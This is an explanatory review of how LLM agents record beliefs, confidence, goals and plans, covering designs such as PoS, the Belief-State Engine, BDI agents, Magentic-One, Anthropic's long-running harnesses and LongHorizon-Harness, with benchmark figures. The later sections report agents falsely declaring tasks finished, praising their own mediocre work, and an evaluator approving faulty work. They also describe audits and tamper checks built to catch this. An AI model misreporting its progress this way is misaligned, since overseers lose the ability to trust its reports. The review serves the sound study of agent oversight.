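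*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests a design closer to ABBEL's. Its agent searches the web to forecast events, such as whether a candidate will win an election. Murphy compared two versions using Gemini 3.1 Pro, one that kept its full history and one that kept only its latest belief, action and result. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, the full-history version scored 72.7 and the other scored 75.1. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so dropping the history may have helped and probably did little harm.

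Unlike Lidayan and colleagues, Murphy found that adding a belief to the full history could also help. It raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. However, each belief in his study includes a probability, the evidence on both sides and a list of open questions, so it is not plain prose.

Those additions may matter, because ordinary summaries tend to leave out uncertainty. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) examined summaries from 15 failed runs and found that two thirds of them stated uncertain things as definite. Agents that relied on summaries also answered more readily and were right less often. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to the format, because a plain summary reduces a range of possibilities to a single estimate. Agent-BRACE instead attaches a degree of certainty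 to each statement.

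## What do structure and probabilities add to a belief record?

Two designs from autumn 2026 change the belief record more than Agent-BRACE does. Progression of States (PoS), by Luo and colleagues, divides the record into linked entries and monitors whether the agent is making progress. The Belief-State Engine replaces the record's sentences with a probability for every possible state of the world, and ordinary code outside the model computes these probabilities.

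### Entities, states and relations

PoS stores the belief at step $t$ in four parts:

$$B_t = (W_t,\; G,\; \Delta^E_t,\; \Delta^A_t)$$

| Part | Contents | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| World state, $W_t$ | Entities, their states and the relations between them | Invoice 1041 (entity) is unpaid (state) and comes from Northgate Paper (relation) |
| Goal, $G$ | The objective and what counts as finished | Pay the approved invoices due in March |
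| Epistemic gaps, $\Delta^E_t$ | What the agent still has to find out | Does the manager agree to this payment? |
| Achievement gaps, $\Delta^A_t$ | What the agent still has to bring about | Invoice 1041 needs paying |

The model writes each state in plain English. Every state and relation also includes its provenance, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and, where available, supporting evidence. The format has no separate part for standing constraints, so a developer would have to write the $5,000 limit into the goal or keep it elsewhere.

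The agent works on one gap at a time until that gap closes. It chooses each action using only the record and the current gap, without the earlier history, so PoS imposes an information bottleneck, as ABBEL does.

### Checking an update before it counts

After each observation, the model proposes a new version of the record. Another call to the same model, which Luo and colleagues call the Belief Sentinel, checks the new or changed entries. It looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, or that contradict the latest observation or other evidence. The agent then reviews the objections, revises its proposal and commits it as the current belief.

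The Sentinel has less power than LedgerAgent's gate because the agent can reject its objections. It may also share the agent's mistakes, since both run on the same model. The audit at each step covers only new and changed entries, so an old entry that has lost its support may remain until the next wider audit. Wider audits run every 8 steps on most tasks and every 32 on the longest.

### Detecting stalled progress

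A consistent record doesn't prevent an agent from wasting its time. It can repeat a useless search or collect facts that have no bearing on the task, which Luo and colleagues call belief trapping. PoS detects this with a health score that it computes over the last eight steps:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = 1 - \max_{X \in \{E, A\}} \big[ P_X \max(S_t, R_t) \big]$$

$P_X$ is the share of gaps of type $X$ (epistemic or achievement) that were open at the start of the window and stayed open throughout. $S_t$ is the share of steps without progress. $R_t$ measures how often the part of the world state that matters for the current gap returns to an earlier condition.

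In a window of only four steps, an agent might fail to find out why a server is slow. Its one epistemic gap stays open throughout, so $P_E = 1$. Three of the four steps bring no progress, so $S_t = 0.75$, and recurrence is lower, say 0.5. The score is 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, which just meets the PoS threshold for reporting trapping (0.25 or below). With progress in two of the four steps, the score would be 0.5 and PoS would not report trapping. Multiplying by $P_X$ also prevents PoS from reporting trapping when an agent advances at every step but has not yet closed its gap, because $S_t$ and $R_t$ are then zero and the score is 1.

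When the score falls too low, the harness adds instructions to the agent's prompt that depend on the kind of stall. If the record has stopped changing, the agent must not repeat the action that changed nothing. If it is cycling between earlier conditions, it must break the cycle, and if it has drifted away from its gap, it must return to it. In one test case, an agent was diagnosing a slow inventory service. It could not tell whether requests were waiting for the database or for the service's own processing, and it kept searching logs that didn't distinguish the two explanations. At step 22, PoS added an instruction to find evidence that would. After three more unproductive steps, the agent found increased processor activity, and at step 27 it correctly identified memory pressure as the cause. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the processor data did not settle the diagnosis by itself.

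In diagnosis tasks, PoS can count a step as progress even if the model has learned nothing. It adds up the sizes of the changes in the model's confidence scores, halves the total and counts the step as progress if the result exceeds 0.30. A model that raised one explanation from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered another from 0.6 to 0.3 would get 0.35. The recurrence measure detects this only if the scores later swing back. A stall also doesn't mean that the agent will fail. On software incidents, PoS detected trapping in 74% of runs with the model Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3, yet Kimi-K3 solved slightly more cases.

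### Four benchmarks, and a fivefold token bill

Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three models on four benchmarks. Two test action: ALFWorld has 134 household tasks, and LOCA-Bench has 525 office and data tasks with up to 256,000 tokens of material. The other two test diagnosis. RCA-100 has 103 software failures, for which the agent must name the faulty component and the type of fault, and ClinDiag has 604 medical cases. The "best alternative" in the table is the strongest of five other methods, one of which keeps the full history.

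| Model and method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, best alternative | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| The same, without consistency check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| The same, without stall detection | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |
| Kimi-K3, best alternative | 91.8% | 70.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
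| Kimi-K3, PoS | 94.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.3, best alternative | 95.5% | 65.9% | 40.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.3, PoS | 97.0% | 70.9% | 49.5% | 52.2% |

PoS came first in all twelve comparisons, but the margins varied. On ALFWorld, the gain was 16 points with Qwen but only two more tasks out of 134 with GLM. The most consistent large gains were on RCA-100. They came from naming the type of fault; with every model, at least one other method located the faulty component more often.

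Much of the benefit comes from maintaining the record rather than from its format. Without the consistency check, PoS did about as well on LOCA-Bench as an agent with its full history (44.6% against 43.6% with Qwen, and slightly worse with the other two models). On RCA-100, PoS still beat every alternative when either safeguard alone was removed, so the structure itself may help with diagnosis. But Luo and colleagues did not remove both safeguards at once or add the same checks to a plain-text record such as ABBEL's, so their results can't separate the value of recording entities and relations from the value of checking the record for mistakes.

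Those rereadings use many tokens. With Qwen on RCA-100, an agent with its full history used about 356,000 tokens per case, while PoS used 1.8 million: 281,000 for choosing actions, 697,000 for updating the beliefs and 822,000 for the Sentinel. PoS solved 40 of the 103 cases and the full-history agent solved 25, so each additional correct diagnosis took nearly ten million extra tokens. That may be worth paying for when a company's payment service is down. But the comparison gave all methods the same limit on actions, not on tokens, so it is unclear how well an ordinary agent would do with five attempts at each case, which would use about as many tokens as PoS.

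Even a good record has limits that checks can't remove. In many of the wrong diagnoses on ClinDiag, the agent had received the correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. PoS succeeded only 36% to 41% of the time on the LOCA-Bench tasks that require operating online shops and similar systems.

### A probability for every possible state

The model sets each confidence score in PoS separately, so the scores do not form a probability distribution. It could give 0.8 to a database fault and 0.7 to a memory fault even if only one of them can be the cause. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a developer instead lists the possible states in advance, along with how each action changes them and how likely each observation is in each state. A short program then computes the belief $b_t$ of decision theory exactly from these figures.

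Suppose a server keeps failing and an engineer considers three causes. She restarts it, and it runs normally for an hour before failing again. Each cause's likelihood is the probability of that observation if that cause is the true one. The program multiplies each cause's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.44.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
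|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded database | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Memory leak | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Failing hardware | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The memory leak becomes the leading explanation, but the record keeps a 27% chance that the database is at fault.

At each step, the language model receives the current distribution and a fixed description of the task, but not the history, and chooses an action. The harness logs each action and observation, along with the distribution before and after each update, so an auditor can recompute every update, which she could not do for a belief that a model wrote. If an observation should have been impossible in every listed state, the program flags it, because the description of the world must be wrong.

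### Does an exact belief beat one in words?

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared three agents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One had only the latest observation, one rewrote a belief in its own words, and one received the computed distribution. They used two small simulations with 40 runs per agent.

In the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in decision theory, a tiger is behind one of two doors. An agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After the agent listens once, opening the door that is more likely to be safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. If the second result agrees with the first, the probability that this door is safe rises to about 97% and the expected value of opening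 it rises to 6.7 points.

The second simulation is a network of six machines, each vulnerable or secure, so it has 64 possible states. The agent scans machines with an unreliable tool and tries to break into the vulnerable ones.

| | Latest observation only | Belief in words | Computed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: opened the safe door | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Tiger: extra readings per run | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
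| Tiger: average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| Network: average return | −5.4 | 7.9 | −2.8 |
| Network: machines compromised | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |

In the Tiger problem, only the agent with the distribution listened again before opening a door. An explicit probability should encourage this behaviour, but the evidence is thin. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same agent again for a separate comparison, it opened the safe door in 21 of 25 runs (84%), and its average return was −9.2. The verbal tracker was also a weak baseline. The scoring program recorded its belief as an even split in every game, so the tracker either ignored the reading or wrote no numbers that the program could extract. A tracker that had written "85% left" might have listened again too.

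On the network, the differences in return could easily be due to chance. The verbal belief matched the true state better than the computed one, with an average squared error of 0.78 against 0.91. An exact calculation can have a larger error here because the agents chose different scans and so had different evidence. When different histories led to the same distribution, the engine's agent behaved more consistently than the agent with the verbal belief, but the agent without any belief was more consistent than both.

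According to the paper's abstract, returns were higher in both simulations, and the study included ten ablations and a replication on a second model. The results section reports only three ablations, no replication, and no clear difference in returns in the network simulation. One ablation skips the part of the update that accounts for changes in the world. Skipping it made little difference, but these simulations could hardly have shown one, because machine states never change in the network simulation and the Tiger problem changes only when a door opens.

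### What the formal guarantee covers

Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that if the model in such an agent chooses its action from the computed distribution alone, the agent's expected return depends on its past only through that distribution. Two histories that lead to the same distribution then lead to the same choice, or the same odds of each choice. This rules out an agent acting differently because the same facts arrived in a different order or wording.

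The theorem does not show that the model chooses well, since an agent that always opened the left door would satisfy it. The theorem requires that the model never receives the raw history and that nothing carries over between calls except the distribution. Most importantly, the developer's description of the world has to be correct. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that if it is wrong, "none of the guarantees survive."

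### Letting the agent ask what is likely

A harness can also let an agent consult beliefs while keeping its history. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such beliefs by hand for three text games and let agents query them without penalty. An ALFWorld agent that needs a spray bottle can ask where it is and receive a list such as "cabinet 1 (0.14), cabinet 2 (0.14)". The bottle could be in any of seven places, so each has a probability of one in seven, or about 0.14. If the agent searches one and finds nothing, the program removes it and raises the other six to about 0.17 each.

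The experiments covered three models and two prompting styles. Combining belief queries with a check that rejects impossible actions improved every agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already solved most tasks in two of the games and became only slightly faster there, but it improved substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where it had more to learn about its surroundings. This fits the idea that strong models need help tracking harder situations but not simple ones.

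To test whether the uncertainty mattered, Kumar and colleagues also ran a version that remembered everything the agent had observed but gave no information about unseen objects. The full belief was consistently better, but it also included the game's rules about which places can hold which objects, which the memory-only version lacked. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had hidden in the garbage can. Without the belief, it searched shelves, cabinets and drawers, where the game never puts eggs, and ran out of steps. With the belief, it searched only the permitted places and found the egg. A written list of those places might have helped just as much.

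A further test by Kumar and colleagues better isolates the effect of probabilities. They changed ALFWorld so that the object was much more likely to be in some hiding places than others. With seven possible places, their formula would put it in the most likely one about 46% of the time. One agent received the places with their probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without probabilities. Both eventually solved a similar share of tasks, but the agent with the probabilities needed fewer steps. The probabilities were exactly right because the researchers had set them.

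### Who supplies the states and the likelihoods?

Outside a game, someone has to list the possibilities. If the server is failing because of an expired security certificate, which is not in the three-cause table, the program will never identify that cause. The probabilities will still add up to one, and the program will not report an error as long as each observation is possible under at least one listed cause. An "other" category helps only if someone can estimate how likely each observation is under causes that nobody has thought of. PoS is more flexible because the model can add a new entity or explanation at any step, but it has no rule for how much to lower the old confidence scores when it does.

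The list also grows quickly, as it did with the forty invoices. For a network of twenty machines, a full table of changes between states would have over a trillion cells for each action. Chattopadhayay and Halder point to established approximations, such as tracking a sample of the states or treating some machines as independent, but they did not test any of them. With an approximation, the guarantee holds only up to an error that they leave for later work.

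Likelihoods are harder to obtain than states. In the server example, everything depends on the 0.9 for a memory leak. If the true figure is 0.4, the leak and the database come out level at about 41% each. Few companies have records from which to estimate such numbers, so a developer may ask a language model for them. Murphy tried this in his forecasting agent, using a version of Bayes' rule that can be written in terms of odds:

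$$\frac{b_T}{1 - b_T} = \frac{b_0}{1 - b_0} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{q_t(1)}{q_t(0)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The left side is the odds of the event after $T$ searches, and $b_0$ is its probability before any search. $q_t(1)$ is the model's estimate of how typical the search result at step $t$ would be if the event were going to happen, and $q_t(0)$ is the corresponding estimate if it were not. $\alpha$ sets how much weight the evidence gets. Murphy notes that these estimates are substitutes for likelihoods and are not guaranteed to be correct.

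The formula also counts every item of evidence as if it were new. Suppose the engineer's agent reads about the same restart in two log files and updates twice. The probability of a memory leak rises from 61% to 83%, although nothing new has happened. Text often repeats information like this. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) applies a similar filter to a model's reasoning and treats the independence of evidence as only an approximation.

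Models' probabilities can be far from what Bayes' rule would give. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the prior probabilities were 0.5 for a rising market, 0.3 for a falling one and 0.2 for a crisis. Given the evidence, the model assigned almost all the probability to a falling market, while a separate reference calculation favoured a rising one. This is a single case, but it shows why correct arithmetic on a model's estimates does not guarantee a correct result. The filter in *Belief at Risk* (2026) also uses evidence from a language model, but its states, the probabilities of moving between them and the weight given to the evidence are fixed in advance, so a reviewer can inspect and dispute each one.

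### Whether a confidence of 0.9 means 90%

A confidence score is calibrated if claims with a score of 0.9 turn out to be true nine times in ten, and likewise for every other score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual measure, the expected calibration error:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\,|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c) - c|\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 when the claim is true. Suppose a store has a hundred entries marked 0.9, of which 70 are true, and a hundred marked 0.6, of which 60 are true. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is their average, 0.1. A low error does not make the scores useful. If 70% of all entries are true, a model that marked every entry 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help an accountant decide which entries to check.

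Models tend to overstate their confidence. Xiong and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse, according to studies cited in *Position* (2026), and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) describes evidence that using tools makes agents overconfident. Confidence scores carry some information, but *DirEAG* (2026) concludes from earlier work that they should not be treated as calibrated by default. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the scores in PoS are calibrated.

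Errors of this kind matter most when software reads the number. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about agents that pass reports to one another, and it applies equally to a gate. Suppose a gate allows a $7,200 payment when the agent is at least 95% sure that nobody has paid the invoice. If such claims are true only 75% of the time, the expected loss from double payments is $1,800 per invoice instead of $360.

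Developers also need to state what a score refers to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent's confidence is its estimate of how likely the whole task is to succeed, which can be low even when the agent is certain of every entry in its store. The probabilities a model assigns to its next words are another kind of score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these can be well calibrated even when the confidence the model states in words is not.

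Training can reduce the problem. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors a model still made after calibration training came with low confidence, so a reader would have had some warning. An operator can also measure calibration if the store keeps its old scores. At the end of March, the finance manager could check every entry that claimed an invoice was unpaid against the bank's books, count how many of those marked 0.9 were right, and adjust the gate's threshold accordingly.

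## How should goals and plans be recorded?

An agent can correctly believe that invoice 1041 is unpaid and still have no reason to pay it. It also needs a goal and a plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment, not just a strong desire. People have limited time to think, and a commitment saves them from deciding the same question repeatedly.

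Suppose the finance manager decides on Monday to pay Northgate on Friday. She now has to work out how to do it, which may include moving money into the right account. She can rule out options that conflict with the payment, such as spending the same money on Thursday, without weighing them up. She doesn't reconsider the decision unless something important changes. Her plan can be incomplete, with the day chosen but not the account.

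In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed this idea into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of software agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines beliefs as the agent's possibly incomplete or wrong information about itself, other agents and its environment. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The manager may want both to pay every supplier early and to keep as much cash as possible, but she can't intend to do both with the same $7,200.

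Rao and Georgeff also asked how long an agent should hold on to an intention. A blindly committed agent continues until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops if it believes success has become impossible, and an open-minded agent stops if it no longer has the goal behind the intention. If the manager cancelled the March payments, a blindly committed invoice agent would keep making them. An open-minded agent must be able to look up which goal each step serves, so its plan record needs a field for that.

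### From an event to the next step

In 1996, Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for BDI agents. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs and a library of plans, as *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains. Each plan has a goal, guards that must hold before the agent may adopt it, and actions. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) sets out this general form. Two plans for paying an invoice might look like this:

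```
+!pay(I) : unpaid(I) & amount(I, A) & A <= 5000
    <- send_payment(I).

+!pay(I) : unpaid(I) & amount(I, A) & A > 5000
    <- !get_approval(I); send_payment(I).
```

The sign `+!` introduces a new goal, the guards follow the colon, and the actions follow the arrow. `I` and `A` stand for any invoice and any amount. The interpreter, which is the program that runs the agent, handles invoice 1041 in these steps:

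1. The agent acquires the goal of paying invoice 1041, and the interpreter adds this to its queue of events.
2. The interpreter looks for relevant plans, meaning those whose goal matches the event. Both plans above are relevant, while a plan for filing emails is not.
3. It checks the guards of the relevant plans against the agent's beliefs. The invoice is unpaid and comes to $7,200, so only the second plan is applicable.
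4. It chooses an applicable plan and makes it an intention. The agent's intentions, in the description of *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), are the partly executed plans it has already committed to.
5. It takes the next step, which here is `!get_approval(1041)`. This is itself a goal, so it becomes a new event, and the interpreter looks for a plan for it in the next cycle. It stacks that plan on top of the payment plan and returns to `send_payment` once the manager has agreed.

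An engineer can pause an AgentSpeak agent at any point and print its beliefs, waiting events and unfinished plans, and can sometimes check its behaviour before it runs. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) uses a related language, GWENDOLEN, because GWENDOLEN agents work with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs for violations of a stated property. The drawback of AgentSpeak is that a programmer has to foresee every situation. If an invoice arrives in euros and no plan has a guard for that, the agent has no plan it can use.

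### When should an agent reconsider?

The interpreter checks a plan's guards when it adopts the plan, then carries out the actions in order. Suppose a colleague pays invoice 1041 while the manager is still considering the request. The agent's beliefs change, but the interpreter doesn't check `unpaid(I)` again, so when the manager agrees, the agent pays the invoice a second time. The programmer could prevent this by adding another check just before the payment. Checking every guard before every action would be safer but slower.

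*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) measured the trade-off between committing to a plan and reconsidering it. A simulated agent moved around a grid where holes appeared and disappeared, and it scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. A bold agent finished each plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and the grid kept changing while it deliberated.

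Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time confirming decisions that were still right. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed closer ones. Which did better also depended on how long planning took. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans but reconsidered after certain events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These generally did better than agents that were simply bold.

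The compromise suits a language-model agent because every reconsideration requires at least one model call. But the harness can trigger reconsideration only if the plan record lists the beliefs each step relies on. If the payment step for invoice 1041 lists B4, the belief that nobody has paid the invoice, the harness can hold that step as soon as B4 changes and ask the model to reconsider, while the other steps can continue.

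### Plans that a language model writes and matches

AgentSpeak compares guards and beliefs as logical formulas, so `unpaid(1041)` doesn't match "Northgate is still waiting for its money". Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) removed this limitation in NatBDI, whose plans are written in restricted English and begin with phrases such as "IF your task is to get the metal pot". A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference) decides whether a plan fits the agent's current beliefs. If no plan fits, the agent uses a policy learned by trial and error.

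*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) reports that 13 hand-written plans substantially improved on the learned policy alone in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. But people had to write each plan for particular objects, so a plan for the metal pot did not work for a glass jar.

Lawton and colleagues, at the University of Utah, built an agent that writes its own plans. One of their test questions asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The agent works through seven phases:

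1. The model extracts facts from the question and describes the kind of problem in general terms, such as "task requires computing a ratio".
2. It turns the request into an intention with a condition for success, here `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`.
3. It searches its library for a plan that fits and writes a new one if it finds none.
4. The harness starts every step whose dependencies are complete. The agent can look up the pace and the distance at the same time, but the division has to wait for both.
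5. After each step, the harness checks that step's own condition. If the check fails, the agent plans again with whatever it has learned so far.
6. When all the steps are complete, the harness checks the condition for the whole intention.
7. After every three intentions, the model looks at how often each plan has succeeded and failed, and keeps, rewrites or removes it.

In phase 3, the model matches plans by reading the intention, the beliefs and the entire library in one prompt. Its choice is a judgment that may come out differently next time, whereas in AgentSpeak the same beliefs always make the same plans applicable, and anyone can repeat the check. Relying on the model's judgment lets one plan serve many questions. The plan's steps refer to roles such as "numerator" and "denominator", so the plan for the Kipchoge question would also fit a question about a snail crossing the Sahara.

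The checks in phases 5 and 6 are stricter. The harness ignores a step's own report of whether it succeeded and looks for the belief that the step was supposed to produce. About 90% of the conditions have this simple form, which ordinary code can check without using tokens. The harness translates the others into a small logic program, or asks a model if that fails.

However, the simple check establishes only that the agent has written a value for `final_answer`. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and concluded that the journey would take 0.00036 hours. That answer still satisfies the condition that `final_answer` be known. A useful completion test would also restrict where the pace may come from, or at least limit it to a plausible range. Conversely, if a step writes the right value under an unexpected name, the harness counts the step as failed,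 or later steps wait for a belief that is never recorded under the expected name.

The results do not yet show that the architecture helps. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53 of the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. The agent answered five correctly whether it started with an empty plan library or with 52 plans from an earlier run. Those plans came from attempts at the same 53 questions, so the test should have favoured reuse. The earlier run allowed three attempts per question and got seven right. Stored plans did improve some of the reasoning. With one, the agent computed 16.95 for a question about Eliud Kipchoge, but the expected answer was 17 and the exact-match scoring marked it wrong.

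Lawton and colleagues blame most of the failures on poor web searches and on the agent searching the web when the answer was in an attached file. They did not run the same model without the BDI loop, so it is unclear whether the loop raised or lowered its score.

### Records in which an agent marks its own work

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) described a Microsoft system with two plan records. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator begins one record, the task ledger, by listing facts that the user gave or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. Listing guesses separately lets the agents use what the model remembers without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then adds a plan in plain English that assigns each step to an agent.

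The progress ledger covers the current step. Before each action, the Orchestrator answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter rises whenever the team is looping or stuck. When the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong and revises the facts and the plan, and all the agents restart with empty contexts. The team is fairly bold by Kinny and Georgeff's distinction. It reconsiders when it stalls, but a plan that has become pointless won't raise the counter while the steps still seem to be succeeding.

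Only the Orchestrator writes these ledgers, and it also decides when the task is complete. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly, so the ledger records what the Orchestrator proposed, which may differ from what the team does. Magentic-One completed 38% of GAIA tasks, 32.8% of tasks on WebArena's simulated websites, and 27.7% of AssistantBench tasks. These 2024 results are for the whole team and don't isolate the ledgers' contribution.

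A plan record can be much smaller. The task ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has four fields: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending item has an owner and every blocked item has a traceable cause. The paper argues that such a format prevents agents from hiding a lack of progress behind vague language. The format does rule out entries such as "nearly there", but a model can still mark unfinished work as "done".

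Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a complete web application over many sessions from a one-line request. At first, the agent attempted everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half built, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job finished. Coding agents make such mistakes often enough that Anthropic designed a record to prevent them.

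Anthropic's solution was to have the agent use its first session only to prepare the project. The agent writes a list of the application's required features, a progress file and a setup script, and makes the first commit in git, which tracks changes to the files. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing the feature and a `passes` field that starts as false. In each later session, the agent reads these files, works on one feature and leaves notes for the next session. If 150 entries are still marked false, the agent has much less reason to conclude that the work is finished.

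According to JR Academy, a training school, later sessions may change an entry's `passes` field but nothing else in it. This restriction is only an instruction to the model. In a separate prompting guide, Anthropic suggests telling the model that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than a text document. But AI Engineer points out, in notes from a 2026 conference, that the format cannot stop a destructive edit.

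The same prompting guide recommends a structured file for the status of each test and free text for progress notes, such as which failure to investigate next. Its sample file marks each test as passing, failing or not started. This improves on a simple `passes` field, where false can mean either that a feature is broken or that nobody has started it. Anthropic's account of the feature list is based on its own engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how often the list prevents either failure.

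### Giving the decision to another agent

In the November design, the session that built a feature also judged whether it worked. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. The new harness therefore used three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that built the features, and an evaluator that tested the running application as a user would.

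Before each block of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. If the result fell below any of the evaluator's thresholds, the generator had to fix it. A single agent given the same one-sentence request produced a game that did not respond to the player, while the three agents produced a playable one. This is a single comparison, and the three-agent version cost over 20 times as much.

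The evaluator also needed supervision, because in early runs it found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the work anyway. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. When Claude Opus 4.6 became available, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into blocks and had the evaluator check the application once at the end. The evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that the new model already handled well. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started building too soon and produced fewer features.

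The planner described what to deliver and left out most of the technical detail, since a mistake in the detail would spread to everything built on it. By the same reasoning, an invoice plan should specify which supplier to pay and how much, and let the agent decide how to search the ledger.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, enforce the separation more strictly. Their system, from Alibaba, gives three roles different powers:

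| Role | Can act on the computer | Can edit the plan record |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | No | Yes |
| Executor | Yes | No |
| Auditor | Can look but not change anything | No, but can propose changes |

The record contains requirements from the user's request, artifacts (such as files the executor has made) and facts about the environment. Each entry is marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and refers to the evidence for it. In each round, the manager picks an unmet requirement and writes a contract with the immediate goal, the acceptance criteria and the limits on how to do the work. The executor starts with an empty context, carries out the contract and reports back. The auditor then inspects the computer directly, using the executor's report only to find where to look.

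The manager may mark an entry as completed only if the audit supports it and finds no sign of tampering. The harness also checks whether the auditor has changed any of the files under inspection. If the auditor has changed any, its report can't count as evidence of completion. The task ends when the audited record satisfies the original request, when the manager needs information or permission from the user, when no allowed step would help, or after 25 rounds.

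In one test, the agent had to use the word processor's menus to standardise 15 headings in a document. An ordinary agent edited the underlying file directly, saw that the headings looked right and stopped. It scored zero because it had not followed the required method. LongHorizon-Harness used the menus, its auditor confirmed the style of every heading in the file, and it scored 0.89.

Another test shows why the order of steps belongs in the record. The agent had to repair a faulty spreadsheet and provide screenshots from before and after the repair. The ordinary agent started the repair before it had taken all the "before" screenshots, and could not recover the missing ones. LongHorizon-Harness had the missing screenshots listed as a pending requirement and took them before starting the repair.

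### What the audits bought

The table shows the share of tasks completed. WeaveBench and OSWorld 2.0 test work in desktop applications, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary agent | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
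| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (34 tasks), Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not given |

The WeaveBench result is the strongest. Both agents used the same model with the same permissions, and the difference was about 33 out of 114 tasks. The OSWorld comparisons are less even, because LongHorizon-Harness could use the command line as well as the screen, while the ordinary agents were limited to one screen action at a time. The improvement with Claude was also only five tasks.

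LongHorizon-Harness differs from an ordinary agent in several ways, including the separate record, the fresh context for each round and the independent audit, so these comparisons don't show which difference matters most. Keeping the record seems to take few tokens, since the manager used 2% to 8% of the tokens, while the auditor used 19% to 38%.

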